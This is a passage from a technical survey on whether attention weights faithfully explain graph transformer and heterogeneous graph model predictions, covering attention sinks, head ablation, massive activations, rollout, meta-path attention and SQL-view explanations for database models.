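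Bismuth trained ten-layer GRIT and GraphGPS models to predict a chemical property of molecules in ZINC, which average about 23 atoms. GRIT's sink rate was 0.09 and GraphGPS's was 0.42, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for small language models reading 23 tokens. GraphGPS therefore forms sinks fairly often, which we would not expect from the argument about natural sinks.

When Bismuth trained GRIT on peptides (short chains of amino acids), GRIT's sink rate fell from 0.238 on the smallest quarter of the graphs to 0.045 on the largest quarter. In language models, by contrast, longer training texts bring stronger sinks. But the sink rate uses a fixed threshold of 0.3, which is harder to reach when more nodes share the attention. The most-attended node received 16.1 times what it would get under uniform attention in the largest graphs, compared with 7.4 times in the smallest.

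### Gated and dot-product scores

GraphGPS scores a pair of nodes with the usual dot product, while GRIT uses a more complicated formula:

$$z^{\text{dot}}_{uj} = \frac{q_u^\top k_j}{\sqrt{h}}, \qquad z^{\text{GRIT}}_{uj} = a^\top \min\Big\{5,\ \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ssq}((q_u + k_j)\odot w_{uj}) + b_{uj}\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of entries in a key. GRIT adds the query and key and multiplies each coordinate of the sum by a gate $w_{uj}$. It computes both the gate and the offset $b_{uj}$ from the random-walk description of the pair. The function ssq takes the square root of a number's absolute value and keeps the number's sign. ReLU and the minimum then limit every coordinate to between 0 and 5, and the learned vector $a$ combines the coordinates into one score.

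The two formulas respond very differently to a node with a large embedding. Suppose one of 23 atoms has a dot-product score of 2 and the others have scores of 0. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 22} = 0.25.$$

Doubling the length of the atom's key doubles the score to 4 and raises the weight to 0.71. Doubling it again raises the weight to 0.99. An atom can therefore receive nearly all the attention because its key is long, provided the key's direction gives a positive score.

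Suppose a gated coordinate in GRIT is 36 and its offset is zero. Its square root is 6, which the limit cuts to 5. If the coordinate doubles to 72, its square root is about 8.5, which the limit also cuts to 5. In layers 2 to 10 of the trained model, at least 96% of the coordinates were at 0 or 5, so larger embeddings could hardly change the scores.

Bismuth tested this by multiplying the embedding of one randomly chosen atom just before an attention layer. The table shows the percentage of heads in which that atom became a sink, for the layer with the largest effect.

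| Model | Embedding × 2 | Embedding × 8 | Embedding × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| GRIT without the limit of 5 | 1.4% | 16.2% | 54.0% |
| GRIT with dot-product scores | 38.8% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| GraphGPS | 11.5% | 26.2% | 32.1% |

The limit matters for extreme embeddings, but it isn't the main reason GRIT rarely forms sinks. Training GRIT without the limit raised the sink rate only from 0.09 to 0.11.

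Replacing GRIT's whole scoring function with a dot product raised the sink rate to 0.68. Bismuth left the random-walk information and the value vectors unchanged, so this is strong evidence that the scoring function causes the difference. Removing message passing from GraphGPS did not lower its sink rate, which was 0.51 after the removal.

The replacement also made GRIT much less accurate, raising its average error from 0.064 to 0.373, and a poorly trained model might form sinks for other reasons. Bismuth therefore compared the two scoring functions in models that received no graph structure. Their errors were almost identical, 0.542 with GRIT's scores and 0.543 with dot products, but their sink rates were 0.21 and 0.53. GRIT's sink rate roughly doubled without graph structure, so that information evidently has some influence too. However, the 0.21 estimate has a wide margin of error (±0.14).

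### Three limits on received attention

The graph itself can also prevent a sink. Bismuth proved that a node's sink score cannot exceed any of three bounds:

$$s_j \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}(j)|},\quad \lambda_r + (1-\lambda_r)\frac{|B(j,r)|}{n},\quad \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}\right\}.$$

The symmetry bound uses $\mathcal{O}(j)$, the set of nodes that are interchangeable with $j$. A permutation-equivariant model must give these nodes equal attention. In a ring of six identical atoms with identical bonds, each atom gets exactly 1/6 of the attention, whatever the model has learned. Laplacian positional encodings can make the attention unequal because their signs are arbitrary. A dot-product transformer with such encodings put 99.9% of its attention on one atom of a symmetric ring.

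The locality bound applies when nodes attend mostly to nearby nodes. $B(j,r)$ is the set of nodes within $r$ steps of $j$, including $j$, and $\lambda_r$ is the largest share of attention that any node sends further than $r$ steps. Suppose an atom in a 23-atom molecule has three neighbours, and no atom sends more than 20% of its attention beyond its neighbours. The atom's sink score is then at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 4/23 ≈ 0.34.

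The range bound depends on $\Delta$, the largest gap between the highest and lowest scores that any one node gives. An atom gets the most attention if its score is higher than all the others by the full gap $\Delta$. For this to reach the threshold of 0.3 among 23 atoms,

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+22} \ge 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{\Delta} \ge \frac{22 \times 0.3}{0.7} = 9.43 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \ge 2.24.$$

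With 269 nodes, the gap would have to be at least 4.74.

None of these bounds explains GRIT's low sink rate on real molecules. Most atoms have no symmetric counterpart, and the models attend far beyond the nearest atoms, with a median $\lambda_1$ of at least 0.91. Symmetry and locality together ruled out a sink in at most 5.1% of heads in any training run. GRIT's limit of 5 also caps its score gap, but the cap was between 2.7 and 11.7 in the trained layers, above the 2.24 required for a sink.

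Bismuth also added a virtual node, with no chemical content and a connection to every atom, to give the models an obvious place for a sink. GRIT's sink rate hardly changed, at 0.095. GraphGPS formed sinks more often, at a rate of 0.56, but usually on a real atom. The virtual node received the most attention in only 10% of the molecules. In those cases its value vector was about a tenth of the average length, so even a large attention weight on it contributed little to the other nodes' embeddings.

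### Removing the most-attended node

To test whether the most-attended atom affects the prediction, Bismuth zeroed all attention to it in every layer. A second run did the same for a random atom. The ablation ratio is the error after the first removal divided by the error after the second, so a ratio of 1 means the most-attended atom mattered no more than a random one. The table also shows the ratio when the model redistributes the removed attention among the other atoms. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals.

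| Model | Sink rate | Error before removal | Ratio, attention removed | Ratio, attention redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.09 | 0.064 | 2.06 ± 0.79 | 1.35 ± 0.62 |
| GRIT with dot-product scores | 0.68 | 0.373 | 1.22 ± 0.43 | 1.23 ± 0.46 |
| GRIT without graph structure | 0.21 | 0.542 | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 1.25 ± 0.17 |
| Dot-product scores without graph structure | 0.53 | 0.543 | 1.15 ± 0.12 | 1.14 ± 0.11 |
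| GraphGPS | 0.42 | 0.072 | 1.01 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| GraphGPS without message passing | 0.51 | 0.200 | 1.11 ± 0.09 | 2.03 ± 2.08 |

The size of the attention weights did not reliably show whether GraphGPS or GRIT depended more on its most-attended atom. In GraphGPS, that atom received 6.9 times the uniform share in the layer with the most sinks, or about 30% of all attention. Removing that attention raised the error no more than removing the attention to a random atom. In GRIT, the most-attended atom received only about 11%, yet the error without it was about twice as high as the error without a random atom.

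The ratios compare total errors, so those for the less accurate models could understate how much more the error rises when the most-attended atom is removed instead of a random one. Suppose a model's error rises from 0.54 to 0.56 without a random atom and to 0.64 without the most-attended one. The ratio is only 1.14, although the second removal raises the error five times as much. The model with GRIT's scoring but no graph structure had a ratio of only 1.17, so gated scoring alone did not produce a high ratio.

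GraphGPS and GRIT are similarly accurate, which makes their comparison more informative. But GraphGPS also has message passing, so its predictions may depend little on attention to any atom. GRIT's result is also uncertain, because its ratio fell to 1.35, with a confidence interval that includes 1, when the model redistributed the removed attention. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from shrinking the attention output rather than from losing that atom's information.

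A node with very high attention in a dot-product model may therefore be no more important than other nodes. The reference nodes that El and colleagues found could be such sinks, since their models also used dot products, but those models were much shallower and did not process molecules. GRIT was the only gated architecture in Bismuth's study, so other models with gated scores may behave differently.

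### Removing whole heads

Even without a sink, an attention map shows only one head or an average over several, and some heads may hardly affect the prediction. Chakraborty and Minary (2025), in *DARTS-GT*, measured the effect of each head on individual predictions. They set the head's output to zero, left the rest of the trained model unchanged and recorded the change in the loss:

$$\delta_{m,\ell} = \text{loss without head } m \text{ of layer } \ell - \text{loss with it}.$$

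A positive value means that the head helped with this prediction, and a negative value means that it made the prediction worse.

These values were compared with drawings of the attention for one peptide with 209 nodes. The table shows heads from GraphGPS and from a standard graph transformer without message passing.

| Model | Head | Attention pattern | Increase in error without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
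| GraphGPS | Layer 0, head 0 | Strongest on node 191, at 18 times the uniform share | 0.317 |
| GraphGPS | Layer 0, head 2 | Spread across many nodes | 0.113 |
| Standard transformer | Layer 0, head 0 | Spread across many nodes | 0.262 |
| Standard transformer | Layer 2, head 1 | Strongest on node 46, at 13 times the uniform share | 0.188 |

In the GraphGPS drawing, the most important head is mostly dark, while the less important one is colourful all over. In the standard transformer, a head with widely spread attention matters most. Chakraborty and Minary describe the colourful GraphGPS head as having minimal impact. That seems to understate its effect, because an error increase of 0.113 is substantial when GraphGPS's average error on this data set is about 0.25. Still, ranking the heads by appearance would have given the wrong order in at least one of the two models.

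They also tested this across the whole peptide data set with their own model, DARTS-GT, which uses message-passing layers to compute its keys and values. For each graph, they correlated how widely each head spread its attention with how much removing that head increased the error. The median correlation was only 0.17, and correlations for individual graphs ranged from −1 to +1, so the spread of a head's attention did not reliably indicate its importance.

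Chakraborty and Minary summarise these results with two measures. Specialization is the standard deviation of $\delta$ over all heads, so it is high when some heads matter much more than others. Focus measures whether the important heads attend to the same nodes. It takes the five heads with the highest $\delta$, lists the 10% of nodes that receive the most attention in each, and averages the overlap between the lists:

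$$\text{Focus} = \text{average over pairs of heads of } \frac{|N_p \cap N_q|}{|N_p \cup N_q|}.$$

If one head's list is nodes 1, 2 and 3 and another's is nodes 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four nodes, so the overlap is 0.5. On MolHIV, a dataset of small molecules, GraphGPS had a median Focus of 0.57 when nodes attended only to their neighbours and 0.11 when they attended to all nodes.

The lists are based on attention alone, without removing nodes to test their effect on the prediction, so a high Focus does not show that the shared nodes matter. An attention sink shared by the five heads would raise Focus even if it had no effect on the output. Focus can also be high when attention is uninformative. If every head gave equal weight to all neighbours, the lists would be identical and Focus would be 1.

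For some predictions, removing any single attention head has almost no effect. For one 17-atom molecule in MolHIV, removing the most important head of a GraphGPS with global attention increased the loss by about five billionths. A drawing of one head's attention would therefore explain very little about such a prediction.

But a small $\delta$ does not prove that a head does nothing, since other heads may compensate for its loss. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports that removing the six heads ranked most influential by its combined score lowered a transformer's F1 score by at most 0.014, and suggests compensation as a reason. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that removing a head can put the model in conditions it was not trained on, and that one head can have several roles. Removing heads in groups as well as one at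 a time would reveal some of this redundancy.

### Massive activations

Large values elsewhere in an attention layer can mislead in a similar way. Massive activations are values inside a model that are far larger than the rest, by one definition more than 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks* (Bini, Marchand-Maillet and Sorbi, 2024) looked for them in three graph transformers that use edge features and attend along edges.

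On ZINC, the massive activations appeared on single and double bonds but not on triple bonds, which make up only 0.26% of the edges. Triple bonds are often chemically significant, so anyone who picked the edges with the largest values would miss them. Bini and colleagues suggest that the model stores these values on edges that carry little information, which leaves the informative edges intact.

They tested this by adding a dummy node with edges to and from every atom, using two new edge types with no chemical meaning. After retraining, the massive activations moved to the dummy edges. This supports their explanation, but doesn't fully separate low information from high frequency, because the dummy edges are also common. A molecule with 23 atoms gains 23 edges of each new type.

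The activations may still matter to the model's calculations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that in language models they act as built-in attention biases, and that removing them can make the model worse. Bini and colleagues added explicit learned biases to their graph models, which greatly reduced the massive activations. Test losses on ZINC rose in all three models, most clearly in GraphiT, from 0.13 to 0.31. Test losses on the toxicity data set Tox21 fell in two of the three. The biases also changed the architecture and required retraining, so these differences can't be attributed to the reduced activations alone.

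In *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology*, Tori, Bini and colleagues (2026) used a task in which they knew which edge was necessary. A signal had to travel from one group of four nodes to another over a single bridge. In some versions, further bridges led to groups with no useful signal. The largest attention outliers were among the many edges inside the groups, even in the layer where the signal had to cross the bridge.

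However, comparing the attention values of edges with the same position in the graph was more informative than picking the largest value overall. In three of the four versions with extra bridges, the necessary bridge had clearly higher values in that layer than the useless ones.

Similar outliers occur when a language model reads a graph as a sequence of tokens. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied one such model, LLaGA, on the Cora citation network. The two tokens with the largest activations were always padding, which fills empty places when a paper has too few neighbours. Removing them lowered accuracy only from 88.4% to 88.0%, while removing two other graph tokens at random lowered it to 80.5%. The padding tokens did not necessarily receive the most attention, so large activations and large attention weights are separate signals.

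### Rollout in deep models

Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers, has a problem of its own in deep models. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied it in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 biomedical measurements. Each measurement is a token that attends to all the others, much like a node in a graph transformer. They used the standard formula, which averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$ to account for the part of the embedding that bypasses attention:

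$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(I + A^{(L)}) \cdots \tfrac{1}{2}(I + A^{(1)}), \qquad \kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|.$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how much the rows of $R$ differ. It is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical, in which case rollout gives the same explanation for every token.

Uniform attention would give $\kappa = 2^{-L}$ for $L$ layers, because each layer halves the token's own share of its row. The measured values were close to this.

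| Layers | Measured $\kappa$ | $\kappa$ with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

With 11 layers, the rows were already almost identical, although accuracy was about the same at every depth. Most of this convergence therefore seems to come from the rollout formula. The same calculation applies to a graph transformer with global attention, where deep rollout could rank the source nodes in the same order for every target. When nodes attend only along edges, convergence takes longer because information needs several layers to cross the graph.

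The shared ranking that remains is not arbitrary. It was much less uniform in trained models than in untrained ones, and on average, at least half of its top six measurements were also in the top six of a gradient-based attribution method, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Across all 72 measurements, however, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Biccari and colleagues did not test the ranking by removing measurements, and they warn against treating rollout as a faithful explanation.

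### Designs that bring weights closer to effects

Attention does pass a removal test in some models. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) uses a GAT whose nodes are image regions. Removing the regions with the highest attention lowered the model's confidence much faster than removing random regions, with a visible difference after just one removal. Removing the regions with the lowest attention had little effect until most regions were gone.

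A graph transformer's design can also bring its attention weights closer to the contributions they are supposed to represent. *Even Sparser Graph Transformers* scales all value vectors in a layer to the same length, so that a small weight on a long vector cannot contribute more than a large weight on a short one. Fixing this length at 1 made the model considerably worse, but learning it preserved performance. The method also sharpens the softmax during training by dividing the scores by a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.05. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the largest weight from 0.67 to 0.87.

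The method first trains a small network in this way and uses its weights to select a few connections per node in each layer. A larger network then trains on only those connections and stays competitive in accuracy, so the selected connections are enough for the task. But because the larger network learns from scratch, we cannot tell from its accuracy which connections the small network's predictions depended on.

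Other design changes can make the weights harder to interpret. Liu, Yiu and colleagues multiply each coordinate of a head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, so that the head can pass on almost nothing. This improved GraphGPS on all five of their benchmarks. But a node with an attention weight of 0.9 contributes very little if the gates are near zero, so a map of the weights alone would overstate its influence.

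## Typed relations in knowledge graphs and databases

Many graphs contain several kinds of nodes and relations. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled edges, such as that a drug targets a protein, and a company's database links customers to orders and orders to products. A model of such a graph could be explained by the kinds of relation it relies on, which are far fewer than the graph's individual edges. Three designs from 2019 and 2020 use attention for this, while more recent work on databases mostly hides columns or joins and measures how the predictions change.

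### A database as a graph

A graph whose nodes and edges have types is called heterogeneous. A relational database is easy to convert into one. Each table has a primary key, which identifies its rows, and may have foreign keys, which refer to rows of other tables. The usual conversion, which *RelBench v2* (2026) follows for its collection of databases, turns every row into a node and every foreign-key reference into an edge. Each node's type comes from its table and each edge's type from its foreign key.

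Take a shop with three customers (Ana, Ben and Cara), two products (a lamp and a desk) and five orders.

| Order | Customer | Product | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | lamp | 40 |
| 2 | Ana | desk | 200 |
| 3 | Ben | lamp | 40 |
| 4 | Ben | lamp | 45 |
| 5 | Cara | desk | 210 |

The graph has ten nodes and ten edges, because each order has one edge to its customer and one to its product. The amount becomes a feature of the order. Customers have no edges to products or to each other, so Ben's features need four message-passing layers to reach Ana, passing through an order, the lamp and another order.

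A meta-path describes such a route by its types alone. The meta-path customer–order–product–order–customer links customers who bought the same product. To count the routes, let $B$ have one row per customer and one column per product, with the number of orders in each cell:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\ 2&0\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BB^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&1\\ 2&4&0\\ 1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

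Two routes join Ana and Ben, both through the lamp. One joins Ana and Cara through the desk, and none joins Ben and Cara.

### Attention over given meta-paths

The Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network (HAN), which Wang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network*, introduced, starts from meta-paths that a person has chosen. It applies attention at two levels. For each meta-path $\Phi$, a node attends to the nodes at the other end of its routes, with scores of the same form as in a GAT. This gives every node one embedding $z_i^\Phi$ per meta-path. The model then computes one weight for each meta-path and adds up the embeddings:

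$$w_\Phi = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} q^\top \tanh(W z_i^\Phi + b), \qquad \beta_\Phi = \frac{\exp(w_\Phi)}{\sum_{\Psi}\exp(w_\Psi)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_\Phi \beta_\Phi z_i^\Phi.$$

Because $w_\Phi$ is an average over all nodes, $\beta_\Phi$ is the same for every node. It shows how heavily the model weights a meta-path overall, but it cannot explain why two customers got different predictions. The weights within a meta-path differ between nodes, but they leave out the intermediate nodes on the path. If Ana attends strongly to Ben, the weight does not show that the lamp connects them, and the amounts of their orders are not used in the calculation.

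Wang and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the weights are interpretable. In ACM, a network of computer science papers, they examined one data-mining paper and the papers that shared an author with it. The model gave the most weight to the paper itself, followed by two other data-mining papers, and little to papers on databases or wireless communication. They also tested how well the model could cluster nodes using each meta-path alone, and meta-paths with more weight did better. In DBLP, a network of authors, papers, conferences and terms, the model gave the most weight to the meta-path linking authors who published at the same conference.

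That ranking is plausible, since Wang and colleagues had labelled the authors' research areas according to their conferences. But they compared only three meta-paths in DBLP and two in ACM, and they did not remove a meta-path from the trained model to see whether its predictions changed. Their comparison of HAN's accuracy with that of versions using equal weights at one of the two levels is more informative. The table gives F1 scores for the smallest training share.

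| Data set | Equal weights for neighbours | Equal weights for meta-paths | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 87.99 | 88.85 | 89.22 |
| DBLP | 92.05 | 92.99 | 93.11 |
| IMDB (films) | 54.17 | 55.01 | 55.73 |

Weighting all meta-paths equally lowers performance by at most 0.72 points here, and by only 0.12 on DBLP. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weights test, the learned weights can therefore explain little. Even so, *HiSE* (2026), which presents an explainer for typed graphs, still describes HAN's weights as reflecting the importance of each meta-path.

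### Meta-paths built from edge types

Choosing meta-paths by hand takes knowledge of the subject and can miss useful ones. *Graph Transformer Networks* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) introduces a model, GTN, that builds them automatically. Despite its name, GTN has no queries or keys. It learns a softmax weight for each edge type and uses these weights to average the adjacency matrices of all types. Multiplying several of these averaged matrices produces every possible meta-path up to a certain length, and each meta-path's score is the product of the weights along it.

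Suppose the first average gives 0.8 to customer–order edges and the second gives 0.6 to order–product edges. The rest of the weight in each goes to the identity matrix $I$, which stands for staying at the same node. Then

$$(0.8A_{CO} + 0.2I)(0.6A_{OP} + 0.4I) = 0.48A_{CO}A_{OP} + 0.32A_{CO} + 0.12A_{OP} + 0.08I.$$

The route from customers through orders to products has a score of 0.48, and the direct step from customers to orders has 0.32. These scores are easy to read, but they don't by themselves measure how much each meta-path contributes. A softmax gives some weight even to impossible sequences, such as two customer–order steps in a row, which connect no nodes. A possible meta-path's contribution also depends on how many routes follow it and on the features of the nodes at the end.

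As evidence of interpretability, Yun and colleagues compared the top-scoring meta-paths with those that experts usually choose. For routes between the nodes to be classified, the expert choices were always among the top three. This is weak evidence for DBLP and ACM, where the limits on length allowed at most three such meta-paths. In their version of DBLP, authors connect only to papers, and papers only to authors and conferences. With at most four steps, there are exactly three meta-paths from author to author, so the top three includes all of them. In ACM, the limit of three steps allows only two meta-paths from paper to paper, both of which experts use, so only the order of the scores could be informative there. On IMDB, the model had six possibilities and ranked the two expert choices first.

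Yun and colleagues did not remove meta-paths from a trained model either. Their closest test used a version without the identity matrix, which could not use short meta-paths. Its F1 score fell from 60.92 to 52.33 on IMDB, but only from 94.18 to 93.91 on DBLP. This is consistent with the learned weights, which were higher for the identity matrix on IMDB, and suggests that the model relies on short meta-paths for that dataset. It does not check the score of any particular meta-path.

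### Parameters for each type

The Heterogeneous Graph Transformer (HGT) does without explicit meta-paths. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer*, gave each node type its own matrices for queries and keys and each edge type its own matrix between them. For an edge $e$ from source $s$ to target $t$, with node types $\tau$ and edge type $\phi$, the score in one head is

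$$\text{score}(s,e,t) = \frac{\mu_{\langle\tau(s),\phi(e),\tau(t)\rangle}}{\sqrt{d}}\; K_{\tau(s)}(s)\, W_{\phi(e)}\, Q_{\tau(t)}(t)^\top.$$

A softmax then runs over all neighbours of $t$, whatever their type. "First author of" and "second author of" have separate edge matrices but share the matrices for authors and papers. This sharing helps with rare relations.

Each combination of types has a learned number $\mu$, which Hu and colleagues describe as the general significance of that combination. However, $\mu$ is not a reliable importance score, because it multiplies the match between query and key, which can be negative. With a match of −2, raising $\mu$ from 1 to 3 changes the numerator from −2 to −6 and so lowers the attention.

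Hu and colleagues trained the model on an academic graph with 179 million nodes and 2.2 billion edges. To show what it had learned, they drew a tree of the relation types that received the most attention in the first two layers. For papers, the top routes ran through a shared venue, through a shared field, and from an institution through its authors. They called these routes automatically learned meta-paths but did not test them. Removing the type-specific parameters and retraining lowered performance by about 4%. This supports the design but doesn't show that the top routes matter.

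Any such ranking of types also depends on whether attention is summed or averaged over the edges of each type. In the full graph, each paper has one venue but about seven fields on average. If every edge had the same weight, fields would rank far above venues by total attention but equal to them by average attention.

### Transformers and foundation models for databases

More recent models take in a whole database. *Relational Graph Transformer* (2025) introduced RelGT, a graph transformer for linked tables. Foundation models are meant to handle new databases without a new model for each task. *RelBench v2* describes KumoRFM, a graph transformer that can learn a task from examples in its input, and Griffin, which combines encoders for tables with a graph neural network. *Relational Transformer* (2025) aims to make predictions on unfamiliar databases with no task-specific training.

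Some competitive systems have no learned relation weights to inspect. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* that models built for single tables can do well on databases if a fixed procedure first turns the linked rows into a fixed-length vector. That procedure has no parameters, so training cannot make it favour one foreign key over another. The model computes any attention only after the relations have been mixed.

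*Explaining GNN Predictions for Compliance*, by the company Kumo, says attention weights are not sufficient explanations even when a model has them, and recommends GNNExplainer or integrated gradients instead.

### Explanations as database queries

*Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning* (Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues, 2026) argues that models of databases are hard to explain for two reasons. First, the model turns records and links into one large numerical expression with many learned parameters. Second, standard explanation methods are designed for predictions that each have their own list of features, but these models compute features by combining rows from several tables, and the links themselves can carry information.

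They propose writing explanations as views, which are named SQL queries. A view can select columns, join two tables along a foreign key, or filter rows by a condition. For the shop, an explanation might be `SELECT order_id, customer_id, product_id, amount FROM orders`, which means that the amounts matter and the model doesn't need the other data columns. A view that selects columns always keeps the keys, because they link the tables.

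Rissaki and colleagues measure the sufficiency of an explanation by its deviation from determinacy:

$$\text{dev}(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\mathbb{E}_{D'}\Big[\text{dist}\big(M_D(s), M_{D'}(s)\big)\ \Big|\ V(D) = V(D')\ \text{for all } V \in E\Big].$$

Here $M_D(s)$ is the prediction for row $s$ on the real database $D$, and $D'$ is an altered database that gives the same answers to every query $V$ in the explanation $E$. If a customer's probability is 0.80 on the real data and 0.78, 0.83, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.81 on five altered copies, the deviation is 0.02. The best explanation minimises the deviation plus a penalty for length.

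The alterations have to suit the kind of view. To test columns, Rissaki and colleagues shuffle the values of all columns outside the explanation. Shuffling is not enough to test joins. The customer column of the orders table contains Ana, Ana, Ben, Ben, Cara, and shuffling it would still leave Ana with two orders, so the output of a model that only counted orders would not change. For joins, they instead replace each foreign key with a random one, which changes the counts.

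### Learning the masks

Testing every set of columns is impossible in a large database, since 110 columns have about $10^{33}$ subsets. Rissaki and colleagues instead learn a mask, much as GNNExplainer does, but with one value per column rather than one per edge. If $x$ is the encoded value in some row and $u$ is the encoded value from a random other row, the model receives

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\,u.$$

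Setting $m = 1$ gives the real value, and $m = 0$ gives the random one. The explanation keeps every column whose final mask value is at least 0.1. Replacing a value with another real one avoids much of the problem that Luo and colleagues found with masks that only shrink messages.

For joins, one mask scales every message along a foreign key, in both directions and in every layer. Here the replacement is a vector of zeros, so the shrinkage remains during the search. The final test uses random foreign keys, so it at least checks the chosen joins under a different kind of change. For filters, the masks apply to groups of rows that satisfy a condition, such as a price range.

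### Results on sixteen tasks

Rissaki and colleagues trained graph neural networks for 16 tasks on six databases from RelBench, covering Formula 1 races, online advertising, a question-and-answer site, clothing sales, social events and clinical trials. The explanations kept 3 to 18 of the 26 to 122 available columns. No earlier method produced SQL explanations for such models, so the researchers built alternatives for comparison. Some ranked columns by the effect of shuffling each one or keeping it alone, and others added one column at a time.

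The learned masks had the lowest deviation on most tasks and on average, and they were 10 to 100 times faster than the alternatives on large databases. However, the comparison used the number of columns that the mask method had selected, and the alternatives were often better with fewer columns. Some explanations were also poor. For predicting the sales of individual products, the deviation stayed above 0.6 out of 1, even with 15 of 33 columns. The distance for numerical predictions may exaggerate this, because it divides the error by the size of the predictions, so a change from 0.01 to 0.03 counts as about 0.5.

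For joins, the masks' advantage was mostly speed. Their average deviation was 0.137, against 0.140 for a search that added one join at a time, and they did better in 15 of 28 comparisons. They took 101 seconds on average, while the search took at least 2,114. Rissaki and colleagues did not compare either method with attention weights and left attention-based models to future work.

They also retrained models on only the data the explanations kept. The table shows AUC in per cent for four of the tasks.

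| Prediction | All data | Kept data only | Share of data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a clinical trial meets its main goal | 71.3 | 69.4 | 79% |
| Whether a user of the question site stays active | 89.9 | 89.6 | 65% |
| Whether a user attends another event | 75.5 | 78.6 | 95% |
| Whether a racing driver qualifies in the top three | 76.5 | 67.3 | 55% |

Most results changed little, so the explanations usually kept enough data for the task, though the racing result is a clear exception. The retrained models learned from scratch, so these figures are weaker evidence about the original model than the deviation is.

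The most convincing evidence comes from tests on the clinical trial database, which has 15 tables and 5.9 million rows, where the researchers planted signals that revealed the outcome. In the first test, they added a table of reviewers' ratings that revealed the outcome. The model's AUC rose to nearly 100, and the method put almost all its mask weight on the rating column. In the second, only ratings in categories A, B and C revealed the outcome, and a filter view identified exactly those categories. In the third, a trial succeeded whenever it had more than one sponsor. The join view found the link between trials and sponsors, while the column view found no important sponsor data, which together show that the model was counting sponsors. These planted signals were strong and simple, so the method might not separate weaker, overlapping ones as well.

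### Agreement between column scores

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to a transformer. It compared four ways of scoring columns on RelGT and on a version of GraphSAGE for typed graphs: the learned mask, the change in predictions when a single column's values are replaced, and two methods of estimating Shapley values.

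Most methods ranked the columns similarly for numerical predictions but agreed much less for classification, and the kind of task mattered more than the choice of model. Replacing single columns often gave nearly the same scores as the Shapley estimates with far less computation. The masks often spread importance differently, probably because they are meant to identify a set of columns that is sufficient together.

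The four methods could also share errors, because they all feed the model altered data. *RelShap* (2026) describes this problem for databases that developers have flattened into one table. Shapley methods fill in missing values from other rows, which can produce combinations that the original tables could never contain. For example, if age and life stage are separate columns, the model might have to score a 20-year-old pensioner. *RelShap* proposes Shapley scores that follow the relations between tables, and can trace each row of the flattened table back to its sources.

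### Tables and joins compared with single edges

Suppose a model predicts that Ana will order again. A list of edge weights might give 0.7 to order 2 and 0.2 to order 1, without showing whether the amount, the date or the product made order 2 important. The SQL view identifies the amount as important but doesn't show which order mattered. Neither shows whether a large amount raises or lowers the predicted probability that she will order again.

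Views are better than edge weights for checking a whole model. A one-line view can cover millions of edges, and a database administrator can run it to spot a leaked column, then remove that column. Edge weights are also poor at showing whether a count matters. If a trial has three sponsors with identical embeddings, attention gives them equal weights whether or not the model uses the number of sponsors.

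Foreign keys also make attention weights harder to interpret. For example, every order has exactly one customer. If a model normalises attention separately for each edge type, the weight from an order to its customer is always 1, even if the customer has no effect on the prediction. HGT avoids this by applying one softmax across all edge types, but then the customer's weight also depends on how many other neighbours the order has.

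The views of Rissaki and colleagues are too general to explain an individual decision. They describe what the model uses across many predictions, so everyone in the customer table gets the same explanation. An investigator who wants to know why the model flagged one account still needs scores for that account's own links. The framework allows views that depend on the row, but Rissaki and colleagues have not yet developed a method for finding them.

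### Additive scores in a knowledge graph

Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, calculate scores for single nodes without using attention. They studied systems that answer questions by retrieving part of a knowledge graph. A graph neural network encodes this part as a vector, which a language model receives together with a text description of the same nodes and edges. They replaced the graph network with an additive model, in which each node contributes a separate term:

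$$s_j = f(x_j)\sum_i \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\,\rho\Big(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\Big).$$

The function $f$ depends only on node $j$'s own features, $d_{ij}$ is its distance from node $i$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. The learned function $\rho$ controls how influence changes with distance. The scores add up exactly to the encoder's total, before a further network converts the result for the language model. The formula that allows this exact sum uses distances but not edge types, so in a typed graph an edge meaning "treats" counts the same as one meaning "causes", and the language model can distinguish them only from the text.

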